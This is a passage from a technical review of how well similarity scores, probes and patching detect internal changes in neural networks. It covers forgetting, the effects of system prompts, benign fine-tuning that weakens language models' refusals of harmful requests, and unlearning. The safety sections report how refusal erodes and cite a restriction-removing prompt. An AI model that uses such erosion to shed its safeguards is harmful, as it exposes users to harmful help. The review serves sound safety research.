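An average over tasks can stay high after one task becomes impossible. In Case 1 above, model B keeps only the largest of model A's three components, and the smallest one separated harmful requests from harmless ones. If z is the pattern of the largest component, both models have a readout of 100z and their agreement is 10,000. If z is the pattern of the smallest, A's readout is z but B's is 0 for every input, so their agreement is 0. CKA is still 0.992, because losing the harmful-request task lowered it by only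 0.0001.

Harvey and colleagues also derive the agreement on the worst possible task, which is the smallest eigenvalue of ½(KL + LK). This doesn't solve the problem, because it can't be above 0 even for two identical models, since centring prevents either model from reading out a target that is the same for every input. Comparing the two models' readouts for a target that matters is more useful, and Harvey and colleagues suggest this for testing specific hypotheses.

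The same framework shows why Procrustes distance is stricter than an average over readouts. Let R be the effective number of directions in which the two Gram matrices differ, after scaling each representation to size 1. If the squared Procrustes distance is 1, halfway along its scale, the average squared difference between readouts is between 1/R and 3/R. That range is 0.5 to 1.5 when R = 2, but only 0.02 to 0.06 when R = 50, so with a large R the readouts can nearly agree on average even though the representations' shapes differ a lot.

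These results assume that every pattern of targets is equally relevant, but in real tasks, similar inputs usually have similar labels. Harvey and colleagues give a more general formula that can weight some tasks above others, but the standard scores don't use it. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) ignores shape altogether and counts two representations as similar if each contains all the information about the input that the other does. By that definition, the made-up layer still counts as similar to the original after its lock-and-bread component shrinks to a tenth of its size.

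### How much does a network forget?

Probes and CKA led to different conclusions about forgetting in continual learning, where a network learns one task after another. In 2021, Ramasesh and colleagues used CKA to study an image classifier that learned to recognize five types of object and then five others. CKA between the network before and after the second task was close to 1 in the early layers but fell to about 0.2 in the deepest ones. They concluded that forgetting was concentrated in the deep layers and severe there.

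Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, repeated the experiment with retrained probes. The table compares their results with the earlier CKA scores.

| Network and block of layers | Linear CKA | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, block 0 | 0.97 | 63.5% | 64.6% | +1.1 |
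| ResNet, block 1 | 0.93 | 68.2% | 69.5% | +1.3 |
| ResNet, block 2 | 0.88 | 71.6% | 71.3% | −0.3 |
| ResNet, block 3 | 0.78 | 77.6% | 76.5% | −1.1 |
| ResNet, block 4 | 0.31 | 80.1% | 79.0% | −1.1 |
| ResNet, block 5 | 0.22 | 85.8% | 80.1% | −5.7 |
| VGG, block 0 | 0.95 | 67.9% | 66.9% | −1.1 |
| VGG, block 1 | 0.93 | 73.6% | 72.5% | −1.1 |
| VGG, block 2 | 0.85 | 78.6% | 75.7% | −2.9 |
| VGG, block 3 | 0.66 | 81.5% | 75.5% | −6.1 |

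CKA and the probes both show the largest change in the deepest block, but they disagree about its size. In ResNet, CKA fell from 0.78 in block 3 to 0.31 in block 4, while probe accuracy dropped by almost the same amount in both blocks. Probe accuracy dropped slightly more in the last VGG block than in the last ResNet block, even though the VGG block had a much higher CKA. CKA also can't distinguish improvement from loss, so it couldn't show that the first two ResNet blocks became slightly more useful for the old task.

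The ResNet's own accuracy on the first task fell from about 85% to 64%, while the probe's fell by 5.7 points, so most of the decline came from a mismatch between the old output layer and the new activations. The gap was larger after a sequence of ten tasks, when a small ResNet's accuracy on the first task fell from 82.2% to 20.8% but a retrained probe still reached 64.8%. In a network four times as wide, the output layer did hardly any better, at 21.2%, but the probe reached 70.5%, which indicates that wider networks retain more.

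The probes may understate forgetting, because features that a network learns from the second set of objects can also help classify the first. A retrained probe can therefore succeed even if the network has kept nothing it learned from the first task. Probing a network trained only on the second task would show how much of the accuracy comes from such features. The CKA scores came from Ramasesh and colleagues' own networks, so small differences between the columns may not be meaningful.

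### Equal accuracy with low CKA

Shkolnikov compared eight image models on the photographs of hands. For each of the 28 pairs of models, he measured CKA and the difference in how well a linear probe could predict five finger angles, measured by R². The Spearman correlation between the two was 0.03 (p = 0.88). DINOv2 and DINOv3 had the highest CKA, 0.881, and their R² differed by 0.033. SigLIP 2 and CLIP had the lowest, 0.412, but their R² differed by only 0.008.

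The models' R² ranged only from 0.479 to 0.559, which left little variation for CKA to predict. Shkolnikov also points out that the probes predict five numbers from about a thousand units, so very different representations can easily support equally good predictions. The result shows that a low CKA is compatible with nearly equal access to a particular property, but not that CKA is unrelated to what models can do in general.

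How much two models differ also depends on which property is measured. DINOv3 and SigLIP 2 differed by 0.003 in R² on finger angles but by 0.152 on head angles, and a single score can't describe both results.

### When CKA does track a loss

CKA can predict a loss of ability well when the models are fine-tuned copies of one parent. In *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning*, Xia (2026) fine-tuned CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to classify satellite photographs or pet breeds. The 48 runs differed in learning rate, random seed and training method. Xia then measured how much of its original accuracy each copy kept on CIFAR-100, a set of images from 100 other categories.

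CKA between each copy and the original, computed on about 200 images from the fine-tuning task, had a Spearman correlation of 0.96 with retained accuracy. The correlation was 0.95 on two more tasks that Xia added as a check. CKA measured after the first of six epochs predicted the final result equally well.

These copies had changed by very different amounts, with some keeping less than 4% of their original accuracy and others keeping all of it. Higher learning rates generally produced both more internal change and more forgetting. Simpler measures did almost as well as CKA, with correlations of −0.92 for the change in the direction of the final outputs and −0.84 for the relative change in the weights. Xia had too few configurations to show that CKA was better than either.

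Retained accuracy here also depends on a fixed readout, because CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with text descriptions, and Xia left the text encoder unchanged. A retrained probe might have shown less forgetting.

Individual scores weren't easy to interpret even when the ranking was good. Fully fine-tuned copies had a CKA of 0.743 after training on textures and 0.676 after training on pets, but both retained about 21% to 22% of their accuracy. A copy trained on traffic signs had a CKA between those two, at 0.711, but retained only 7%.

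### Instructions that barely lower CKA

In language models, a probe can detect a change that CKA almost entirely misses. System prompts are the instructions that precede a user's message. *The System Prompt Illusion* (Usama and Chang, 2026) compared activations with and without each of 20 system prompts in 17 models of up to 72 billion parameters. In the 14 smaller models, average CKA was between 0.88 and 1, depending on the layer. A linear probe could identify the prompt's category, such as safety or formatting, with an average accuracy of 97.8%, compared with 21% for guessing.

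Part of the explanation is that CKA responds weakly to small changes. If E is the change in the activations, Usama and Chang show that for small changes

1 − CKA ≤ 2‖E‖² / ‖XᵀX‖, approximately

Halving the change therefore cuts this limit to a quarter. Centring has an even stronger effect. Usama and Chang computed CKA over the tokens of each query. If a system prompt added the same vector to every token's activations, centring would remove it and CKA would be exactly 1. The probe used the difference between the activations with and without the prompt, so it could detect that vector directly. Another similarity score would hardly have helped, since CKA and Procrustes had a correlation of 0.99 in this study.

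The probe may have achieved some of its accuracy by recognising individual prompts rather than detecting anything common to a category, which is the problem that control tasks address. There were only 19 different prompts, each combined with 100 queries, so this could have happened if the same prompts appeared in both training and test data. Assigning the prompts to random categories, or testing on entirely new prompts, would show whether it did.

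Usama and Chang found that safety prompts lowered CKA less than any other category except near-empty instructions, and they conclude that models register safety instructions without deeply acting on them. But their queries covered general facts, reasoning and creative writing, so the safety instructions usually didn't apply. They also found that restrictive prompts and a prompt removing all restrictions lowered CKA by similar amounts at the same layers, with a correlation of 0.997. They conclude that both kinds of prompt use identical computational pathways, but two changes of equal size can point in opposite directions.

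### Activation patching

Activation patching tests whether a model uses a piece of information. Take the film review "a sometimes tedious film", one of the examples that Li and colleagues use, and a model that classifies it as negative:

1. Run the model on the review and record the correct answer's lead, which is its score minus the highest score of any wrong answer.
2. Replace "tedious" with a placeholder, run the model again and save its activations.
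3. Run the original review once more, but replace one component's output with the saved output from step 2.
4. Measure how far the lead falls.

A large drop shows that the model used information in the component's output for this answer. The method can also test an edge, the connection between one component's output and another's input. But each edge takes a separate run to test, and even a small language model has tens of thousands of edges.

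Edge attribution patching estimates all the effects at once. For an edge from component u to component v, the score is

S = | average over inputs x of ∇L(x) · (a(x) − a(x′)) |

L is the correct answer's lead and x′ is the corrupted input. The difference a(x) − a(x′) is how much v's input changes when u's output comes from the corrupted run. The gradient ∇L(x) measures how strongly the lead responds to small changes in v's input. If the gradient is 2 and the difference is 0.5, the estimated effect is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

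The estimate assumes that the lead changes linearly with each activation. Suppose the lead rises from 0 to 5 as an activation goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 5. If the activation is 3 on the original text and 0 on the corrupted text, the gradient at 3 is zero, so the edge's score is zero, although patching would reduce the lead from 5 to 0. Averaging scores across inputs before taking the absolute value can also hide an edge that raises the lead on some inputs and lowers it equally on others. Even exact patching can miss a component if another one supplies the same information.

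### Are the layers that change most the ones that matter?

Li and colleagues used this method on four fine-tuned language models and found that the layers that changed most were often not the ones with the most important edges. To check the estimates, they actually patched the 400 highest-scoring edges. This reduced performance by 79% to 86%, while patching 400 random edges reduced it by 44% to 67%. In a separate test, they set every edge outside the top 400 to zero, and the models kept at least 90% of their performance.

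These results are hard to reconcile. If the other edges contribute so little, patching 400 random ones should do little damage, because few of them would be in the top 400. One possible explanation is that activations from a corrupted input add misleading information, while zeros only remove information. The ranking also depends somewhat on how the input is corrupted. When Li and colleagues replaced the placeholder with other words in one model and task, the new edge scores correlated with the original ones at 0.71 to 0.72.

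The evidence that change and importance are unrelated is mostly visual. Li and colleagues call the relationship weak but give no correlation coefficient. They report how evenly importance is spread across layers, on a scale from 0 (all in one layer) to 1 (uniform). The values were between 0.40 and 0.74, and importance was always more concentrated than the changes in attention (how the model distributes weight across earlier tokens). That comparison shows that a few layers dominate, but not whether those layers are the ones that changed.

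Li and colleagues mainly measured what each layer represents with the logit lens, which applies the model's final output layer to the activations of earlier layers. They call this probing, but the logit lens is a fixed readout that was never trained for those layers, so poor results in early layers don't show that task information is absent there.

The importance scores also depend on the model's output, so Li and colleagues added a comparison using CKA, which doesn't. For every model and task, CKA between the original and fine-tuned models fell most in the last tenth of the layers, to about 0.7–0.9. But each layer's activations reflect changes in all earlier layers, so a low score near the end of a network doesn't show that fine-tuning changed the weights there most. This makes it a poor guide to where the new behaviour comes from.

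Li and colleagues also found that, across pairs of unrelated tasks, fine-tuning on one task hurt the other more when the two shared a larger number of important edges. They tested the shared components by freezing them during fine-tuning, which improved performance on the other task in all nine cases, by between 2% and 84%. They did not compare this with freezing an equal number of other components, which might also have limited the damage.

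Other studies have found that the most changed layers do matter. Usama and Chang ran their models with a system prompt, then replaced the activations at five layers with those from a run without it. On ten programming queries, they measured how much of the output still looked like code. In 16 of 17 models, replacing activations at the five layers with the lowest CKA had more effect than replacing them at the five with the highest. In the three largest models, the effect was above 0.42 for the most changed layers and below 0.03 for the least changed. This result is partly built into the test, because where CKA is close to 1, the replacement activations are usually almost the same as the originals.

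*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that changing the training method of robot-control models mainly altered the last third of their layers. Those layers also contained the learned movement programs that depend on particular positions.

The contrast with Li and colleagues arises partly because the two studies asked different questions. Usama and Chang tested which layers carry the effect of adding an instruction, so a layer that the instruction leaves unchanged can't carry much of it. Li and colleagues tested which components the fine-tuned model needs to perform the task. Many of those may have existed before fine-tuning, and a component can be essential to the task even if fine-tuning didn't change it.

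## Conflicting verdicts on how fine-tuning affects safety

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually teach it to refuse harmful requests by fine-tuning it on examples of such requests paired with refusals. They often train it further on human judgements of which of two answers is better. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) further trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on roughly 10,000 harmful requests with refusals written by GPT-4o. The models had complied with 6% to 7% of the requests in HEx-PHI, a collection of harmful prompts, and after this training they complied with none.

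Later fine-tuning on ordinary tasks can weaken refusal, even if the training data contain nothing harmful. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues, 2026) studies such side effects by comparing 213 publicly shared fine-tuned models with their base models on 1,523 safety prompts.

Researchers disagree about what fine-tuning changes inside these models. A model may no longer distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones internally, or it may still distinguish them but answer the harmful ones anyway. Similarity scores, probes and measures of separation have supported different explanations.

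### Comparing change on harmful and harmless prompts

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned the 3B and 7B versions of Qwen2.5-Instruct on 10,000 worked solutions to mathematics, coding and general reasoning problems. The share of HEx-PHI prompts that received a harmful answer rose from 10.0% to 20.3% for the 3B model and from 13.3% to 25.3% for the 7B model. Accuracy on graduate-level science questions stayed within three points of the original. Qwen2.5-14B, Gemma 3 4B and Ministral 3 3B gave fewer harmful answers after training on data from the same collection, so the effect depends on the model.

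To find out where the two affected models had changed, Zhu and colleagues computed linear CKA between the original and the fine-tuned version at every layer. They did this once for the 300 HEx-PHI prompts and once for 300 harmless prompts from Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions. They used the activations at the last token of each prompt and calculated

ratio = (1 − CKA on harmful prompts) / (1 − CKA on harmless prompts)

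Dividing by the change on harmless prompts is meant to cancel general effects of fine-tuning, such as a new answer format. A ratio of 2 means the CKA distance is twice as large on harmful prompts as on harmless ones. The table shows a few of the layers, numbered from 0.

| Model and layer | CKA, harmful prompts | CKA, harmless prompts | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, layer 6 | 0.976 | 0.989 | 2.21 |
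| 3B, layer 14 | 0.929 | 0.918 | 0.87 |
| 3B, layer 23 | 0.819 | 0.920 | 2.27 |
| 3B, layer 35 (last) | 0.459 | 0.472 | 1.02 |
| 7B, layer 10 | 0.913 | 0.934 | 1.31 |
| 7B, layer 17 | 0.780 | 0.853 | 1.50 |
| 7B, layer 26 | 0.713 | 0.594 | 0.71 |

In the 3B model, the ratio peaked at 2.27 in layer 23 and was at least 1.45 from layer 20 to layer 26. In the 7B model, it ranged from 1.25 to 1.50 in layers 15 to 19. Zhu and colleagues call these ranges the safety-decision layers. Ordinary CKA would have identified the last layer of each model instead, even though the 3B model's last layer changed almost equally on both kinds of prompt and the 7B model's last seven layers changed more on harmless prompts.

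### How a ratio can create a finding

The early layers of the 3B model also have high ratios, between 1.20 and 2.21 in layers 2 to 11. Four of the model's five highest ratios are in layers 2 to 6. Anyone who ranked the layers by ratio alone would conclude that safety-related change begins almost at the input.

The CKA distances in these early layers are below 0.035 even on harmful prompts, and Zhu and colleagues treat the high ratios there as noise. A ratio is unstable when its denominator is close to zero. If the harmless CKA in layer 6 were lower by 0.005, the ratio there would drop from 2.2 to 1.5. The same shift in layer 23 would lower the ratio only from 2.27 to 2.13.

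Subtracting one distance from the other, instead of dividing, avoids this problem. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts is then 0.10 in layer 23, still the largest in the model, and at most 0.014 in layers 2 to 11. But subtraction also changes which other layers appear to matter. Layer 30, for example, moves up to third place, although its ratio is only 1.22.

All ten layers from 2 to 11 have ratios above 1, which could reflect a real but slight difference, although neighbouring layers share much of their activations, so they aren't ten independent pieces of evidence. Recomputing the ratio on random resamples of the prompts would show how stable it is. The differences in the early layers of the 7B model are harder to dismiss as noise. Layer 10 has a ratio of 1.31 and a distance of 0.087 on harmful prompts, while layer 19, which Zhu and colleagues count as a safety-decision layer,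 has a ratio of only 1.25.

The choice of prompts can also push the ratio away from 1. CKA distance depends on the size of a change relative to the spread of the prompts' representations. Suppose fine-tuning shifts every prompt's representation by a small random amount of the same size, and the representations of harmful prompts have half the variance of the harmless ones but are otherwise arranged similarly. The ratio would be about 2, even though nothing specific to safety had changed. HEx-PHI prompts all ask for harmful help, so they may well be less varied than Alpaca's. A fair reference value could come from two sets of harmless prompts that differ in variety, or from models that stayed safe after the same training.

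### Two probes with opposite results

Zhu and colleagues also trained two linear probes at each layer, separately for the original and fine-tuned models. One probe classified the 600 prompts as harmful or harmless. Its accuracy went from 98.1% to 98.3% for the 3B model and from 98.3% to 98.6% for the 7B model. From this probe alone, a developer could have concluded that fine-tuning had changed nothing relevant to safety.

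The other probe used only the harmful prompts and predicted whether the model would refuse or comply. After fine-tuning, the probe did no better at any layer than always guessing the more common outcome. Zhu and colleagues conclude that the models still recognise harmful requests but no longer reliably act on that recognition.

The collapse of the refusal probe is less dramatic than it sounds. The original 3B model refused about 274 of the 300 requests, so always guessing "refuse" would be right about 91% of the time. The probe first beat this baseline at layer 18, where it scored 92.3% against 91.7%, a difference of about two prompts. It also had only about 26 examples of compliance to learn from, each represented by 2,048 units.

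The baseline accuracy from always guessing "refuse" falls as refusals become rarer. If a model answers 20% of harmful requests, that guess is right only 80% of the time, so a probe's accuracy can drop by ten points or more just because the outcomes are more mixed. Zhu and colleagues write in their introduction that the refusal rate fell from over 90% to chance, but those figures are for the probe's accuracy. The fine-tuned 3B model still avoided giving a harmful answer to about 80% of the requests.

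The probe may also read the activations too early. After fine-tuning, 46% of the 3B model's responses to HEx-PHI and 60% of the 7B model's began with a long passage of written reasoning, which the original models never produced. About 40% of the responses with such reasoning were harmful, compared with 2% to 4% of the others. If the answer is determined during the reasoning, a probe at the end of the prompt can't detect it. The 14B model's results fit this explanation, since it almost never wrote such reasoning and its refusal probe improved from a peak of 95% to 97%, against a baseline of 93%.

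### Testing the layers by constraining them

To test whether the layers with high ratios matter, Zhu and colleagues repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that discouraged movement along a safety direction in selected layers. They estimated this direction at each layer of the original model as the average difference between the layer's activations for refusing and for complying with 520 harmful requests.

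In the 7B model, penalising layers 15 to 19 lowered the rate of harmful answers from 25.3% to 11.3%. Also penalising layers 20 to 23, three of which have ratios below 1, raised it to 19.3%. In the 3B model, penalising layers 20 to 26 lowered the rate only to 18.7%, but penalising layers 19 to 32 lowered it to 10.0%, the same as in the original model. Zhu and colleagues take these results as evidence that a ratio of 1 is a meaningful boundary.

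The evidence for the boundary is weak because the outcome varies so much. With layers 19 to 32 of the 3B model held fixed, changing only the strength of the penalty gave rates between 7.7% and 18.0%, with no clear trend. The eight-point difference in the 7B model could be the same kind of variation. The count of harmful answers also doesn't show that the repaired 3B model got stuck in repetitive reasoning on 181 of the 300 prompts. These responses counted as refusals, even though 56 of them contained some harmful content.

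Linking each prompt's movement to the harm in its answer would give more direct evidence. Zhu and colleagues report correlations between movement and change in harmfulness score of 0.475 for the 3B model and 0.277 for the 7B model, among the roughly 100 prompts per model whose score changed. They take this to mean that harm increased more where prompts moved further towards compliance. But they define movement towards compliance as negative, so the correlations should be negative if they are right, unless they subtracted the fine-tuned model's harmfulness score from the original's.

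### Are harmful prompts still separable?

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *DataShield*, reached a similar conclusion about recognition with Llama 3 8B Instruct. They fine-tuned the model on ordinary instructions and compared its activations on harmful prompts before and after. From the middle layers onwards, the activations moved far along the direction that separates complying answers from refusals, but only slightly along the direction that separates harmless prompts from harmful ones. Plots of the main principal components showed harmful and harmless prompts in clearly separate groups before and after fine-tuning.

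Tan, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Q-realign*, found that fine-tuning markedly reduced the separation in Llama 2 7B Chat. They measured it as

S = distance between the two groups' centres / average distance of a prompt from its own group's centre

S fell in most layers, and it fell further when the training data included harmful examples. Tan and colleagues also generated text directly from the middle layers' activations. In the original model, these layers already produced refusals to nearly all harmful requests, but after fine-tuning they produced far fewer. They suggest that the loss of separation causes the loss of safety.

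The table compares the two studies with the harm probe described above.

| | Zhang and colleagues | Tan and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 3 8B Instruct | Llama 2 7B Chat | Qwen2.5 3B and 7B Instruct |
| Fine-tuning data | Ordinary instructions | Ordinary instructions, alone or mixed with harmful examples | Reasoning problems |
| Activations | Last token of the prompt | Average over tokens | Last token of the prompt |
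| Measure of separation | Plots of principal components | S, plus plots | Linear probe |
| After fine-tuning | Clearly separable | Much less separable | About 98% accuracy, as before |

The training data explain part of the difference. Training a model to answer harmful requests like any others directly favors similar representations of harmful and harmless requests. In Tan and colleagues' tests, the fine-tuned model gave harmful answers to 3.1% of harmful prompts after training on ordinary instructions alone, and to 40.4% when 5% of the training examples were harmful. But the data can't explain all of the difference, because their plots show the representations of harmful and harmless prompts moving closer and partly overlapping even after purely harmless training.

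The measures also measure different properties. A probe tests whether any flat boundary separates the groups, while S compares the gap between the groups with their spread in every direction. Suppose the centres of the two groups are 6 units apart and every prompt lies 1 unit from its own centre, along the line between the centres, so S is 6. If fine-tuning then moves each prompt 2 units at right angles to that line without moving the centres, each prompt is √5, or about 2.24, units from its centre. S falls to 2.7, even though the same boundary still separates the groups perfectly.

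The choice of tokens may matter as well. Averaging over a prompt's tokens weights them all equally, whereas the last token comes after the whole request, just before the model starts to reply. Fine-tuning could make the averaged activations less separated while leaving the last token's activations well separated.

So harmful prompts may move closer to harmless ones and still be easy to tell apart. Researchers could check this by computing S and training new probes on the same models, for both the last token and the average. They would also need harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a frozen computer process, because HEx-PHI and Alpaca differ in style and subject. A probe with 98% accuracy may partly be detecting which collection a prompt came from.

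### Is the decisive change in the last layer?

Guo and colleagues agree that fine-tuning leaves safety information in place, but they place the decisive change at the end of the network. Using the logit lens, they compared how strongly each layer's activations favoured words that begin a refusal and words that begin a compliant answer. In Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on ordinary instructions, the refusal signal still grew through the later layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended up higher.

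They then replaced the fine-tuned model's activations with those of the safer model, one layer at a time. The effect grew with depth, and replacing the last layer's activations restored 96.9% of the lead that refusal words had lost. This result seems to conflict with the CKA ratio, which was between 1.02 and 1.05 in the last three layers of Qwen2.5-3B and below 1 in the last seven layers of the 7B model.

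The two results are compatible because the replacement test doesn't show where the change began. The last layer's activations carry the effects of every earlier layer, so replacing them will almost certainly transfer the behaviour. The CKA ratio can also hide a relevant change. If the last layer changes a great deal on every prompt, the ratio will be near 1 even if the change includes the small shift that turns a refusal into an answer.

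Guo and colleagues offer other evidence for the last layer. They used the largest eigenvalue of the Fisher matrix to measure how sensitive the probability of a refusal was to changes in the weights. In part of the last layer, this sensitivity rose 11.2-fold after fine-tuning, compared with 1.2-fold for the correct answers to science questions. However, the gradients behind this measure tend to grow whenever the target answer becomes less likely, so the increase may partly result from the weaker refusals rather than cause them. Retraining provides better evidence that the information survives, since ten safety examples were enough to bring the rate of compliance back to zero.

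Differences in training method also make these studies hard to compare, because two papers on "benign fine-tuning" of an 8-billion-parameter model can report very different amounts of damage. Guo and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on the same ordinary data in two ways. The model complied with 75.4% of harmful requests after they updated all its weights, but with only 2.4% after they used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small additional matrices. The other three studies of internal change in this section used LoRA.

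### Matched behaviour with different internal readings

Models that refuse equally often can also differ internally. *DANGERLENS* (Yang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of Qwen1.5 models at three sizes. Both models in each pair finished with the same safety training, but one had earlier been trained on harmful examples. On average, every model complied with fewer than 0.5% of the harmful requests in a standard test.

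Yang and colleagues took activations at four points in each model's reply and translated them into the 20 words they most strongly indicated. They did this with a Jacobian lens, which estimates how activations in a middle layer affect those in the last layer. A separate language model counted the words that named a harmful goal or a means of achieving it. The table shows how many more such words per list of 20 appeared in the model with the earlier harmful training, averaged over layers between 45% and 90% of the way through the network.

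| Method of translation | 0.5B | 4B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian lens fitted to each model | 0.111 | 0.121 | 0.100 |
| One Jacobian lens for both models | 0.136 | 0.302 | 0.242 |
| Logit lens | −0.006 | 0.052 | 0.035 |

(These figures come from one training run per size.)

The models in each pair had nearly the same refusal rate, but most of the readings differed. The size of the difference depended heavily on the method, and the logit lens showed essentially no difference for the smallest models. Even the largest difference was less than a third of a word in a list of 20.

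Part of the gap may come from differences between the replies. Yang and colleagues read each model's activations during its own reply, so the two models were usually processing different text. Having both models process the same refusal would remove this difference. Like a probe, the lens also can't show whether the model uses the concepts the lens detects.

### A narrow change in a global score

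CKA centres the representations, so it can miss a shift towards compliance just as it can miss the effect of a system prompt. If fine-tuning moved the representation of every harmful prompt by the same amount in that direction, the model might answer all of them while CKA on the harmful prompts stayed at 1. The harmful-to-harmless ratio would also miss this shift, because it measures the movement of harmful prompts only relative to one another.

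Measuring movement along a chosen direction can detect such a shift. Zhu and colleagues found that harmful prompts had moved an average of 7.08 units towards compliance along the safety direction in layers 15 to 19 of the 7B model. But measuring along a single direction can also miss the change. In layers 20 to 26 of the 3B model, movements in opposite directions nearly cancelled out, so the average was only 0.013 units, even though that model's rate of harmful answers had doubled.

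CKA can also be low for reasons that have little to do with refusal. Zhu and colleagues estimated a reasoning direction, which separates correct from incorrect solutions, and compared it with the safety direction after whitening the activations. In the layers with the highest ratios, the cosine similarity averaged about −0.13, so only about 1.7% of the squared length of a step along the reasoning direction lies along the safety direction. A global score mostly reflects the other 98%. Another fine-tuned copy could therefore have almost the same CKA with the original and still refuse as reliably as before, if its changes avoided the small part that affects refusal.

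## Conflicting verdicts on whether unlearned knowledge is gone

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a trained model without retraining it from scratch. A developer might need it because someone has asked to have their own personal data erased, or because the model has memorised copyrighted or dangerous text. The data to be removed are called the forget set, and the rest of the training data are the retain set. The ideal result is the retrained reference, a model trained from scratch on the retain set alone.

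Researchers usually test unlearning through a model's outputs. They check that accuracy is low on the forget set and high on the retain set. Many also run a membership inference attack, which guesses from the outputs whether an example was in the training data.

A model can pass accuracy tests for unlearning with its hidden layers intact. If we lower only an image classifier's output score for "airplane", accuracy on airplanes can drop to 0, but a new output layer trained on the same activations would recognise them as well as before. *POUR* (Le, Peng and colleagues, 2025) proposes a similar method, POUR-P, which subtracts the forgotten class's direction from the activations just before the output layer. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, this lowered accuracy on the forgotten class from 95% to 0 and left the earlier layers unchanged.

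### Distance from the original or closeness to a retrained model

Measures of internal change can detect this problem, but the verdict depends on the reference. One approach compares the unlearned model with the original and counts a larger distance as more forgetting. Another compares it with a retrained reference and counts a smaller distance as better. Here are some invented CKA scores on a forget set:

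| Model | CKA with the original | CKA with the retrained reference |
|---|---|---|
| Method A | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Method B | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Retrained reference | 0.60 | 1.00 |

Method A moves the representation farthest from the original, but Method B's result is closer to the retrained reference. The retrained reference itself ranks last on distance from the original, and Method A could have ranked first on that measure by scrambling the representation.

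Le and colleagues scored real models against two references, a retrained model and the original model. The score is the harmonic mean of F and R, 2FR/(F + R). R is the scored model's CKA with the reference on the retain set. F is its CKA with the reference on the forget set if the reference is the retrained model, and 1 minus that CKA if it is the original. The table gives results for CIFAR-10. POUR-D is a version of POUR that trains the earlier layers to reproduce POUR-P's activations on the forget set.

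| Model | Score against the original | Score against a retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched original | 0.00 | 0.42 |
| Gradient ascent (training to raise the error on the forget set) | 0.79 | 0.29 |
| POUR-D | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Fine-tuning on the retain set | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Retrained model | 0.84 | 1.00 |

POUR-D does better than fine-tuning on the first score and much worse on the second. Le and colleagues leave fine-tuning out of their ranking because it needs the retain set, which a developer may no longer have. They write that the two scores generally follow a similar trend, but gradient ascent gets 0.79 on the first and falls below the untouched original on the second. On CIFAR-100, POUR-D scored 0.65 against the retrained model, while the untouched original scored 0.68, so by that measure unlearning made the model slightly less similar to the retrained one.

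### Image models that change mainly in the last layer

*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (Kim, Cha and Kim, 2025) reports a larger test of nine unlearning methods on an image classifier trained on ImageNet, with 100 of its 1,000 classes as the forget set. Some methods did very well when judged by the model's outputs. Pseudo-labelling, which relabels each forgotten image with the most likely remaining class, left 1.0% accuracy on the forget set and 79.5% on the retain set, compared with 0% and 76.0% for a retrained model.

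However, by CKA, every unlearned model was more similar to the original than to the retrained model. Kim and colleagues then repeated the unlearning but trained only the last layer. For most methods, the resulting model closely resembled the model from the first unlearning run in its representations and output scores, so the methods had mainly changed the last layer.

The comparison with the original isn't entirely fair, because an unlearned model starts from the original's weights while a retrained model is trained from scratch. Training a second original model with a new seed would show how much of the gap comes from chance.

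Kim and colleagues added a test on three other image datasets. They classified each test image by a vote among its five nearest neighbours in activation space, and compared the accuracy with the retrained model's. The table shows results for photographs of birds.

| Model | Neighbour accuracy | CKA with the retrained model |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 43.4% | 0.82 |
| Retrained | 36.9% | 1.00 |
| Pseudo-labelling | 43.3% | 0.85 |
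| DUCK | 39.0% | 0.83 |
| Contrastive unlearning | 33.9% | 0.76 |
| SCRUB | 42.2% | 0.64 |
| Gradient ascent | 10.4% | 0.10 |

(DUCK moves forgotten images towards the nearest wrong class. SCRUB trains the model to disagree with the original on the forget set and agree with it elsewhere.)

Retraining without the 100 classes lowered accuracy on birds by 6.5 points, while pseudo-labelling barely lowered it and gradient ascent simply damaged the model. By this test, the pseudo-labelled model kept features it should have lost, although it has the highest CKA of any unlearned model in the table.

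Kim and colleagues combine the two tests by multiplying CKA by 1 minus the gap in neighbour accuracy. Averaged over the three datasets, DUCK scored 0.85 and pseudo-labelling 0.84, the two highest scores among the nine methods. The original model, before any unlearning, would score 0.81 by the same formula, so most of a score of 0.84 requires no unlearning.

Part of the difficulty is that ImageNet has many similar classes, so after 100 are removed at random, a model can still learn the same features from others. The CKA between the original and retrained models was still about 0.88. Kim and colleagues therefore also chose forget classes that resembled the images in the test dataset. As the number of these classes rose from 100 to 300, pseudo-labelling and DUCK kept their high output scores, but their combined CKA and neighbour scores fell.

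### Reversible and irreversible forgetting in language models

Training a large language model from scratch usually costs too much to provide a reference. Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, instead compared unlearned language models with the originals, using four measures:

- PCA similarity is the cosine between a layer's first principal component before and after unlearning.
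- PCA shift is how far the layer's average activation moves in the plane of the original's two largest components.
- Linear CKA compares the layer's activations before and after unlearning.
- Fisher information estimates how strongly the predictions depend on each weight, using the average squared gradient.

PCA shift can detect a movement shared by all inputs, which CKA removes by centring. But the PCA measures track only one or two directions, so they can miss changes in other directions.

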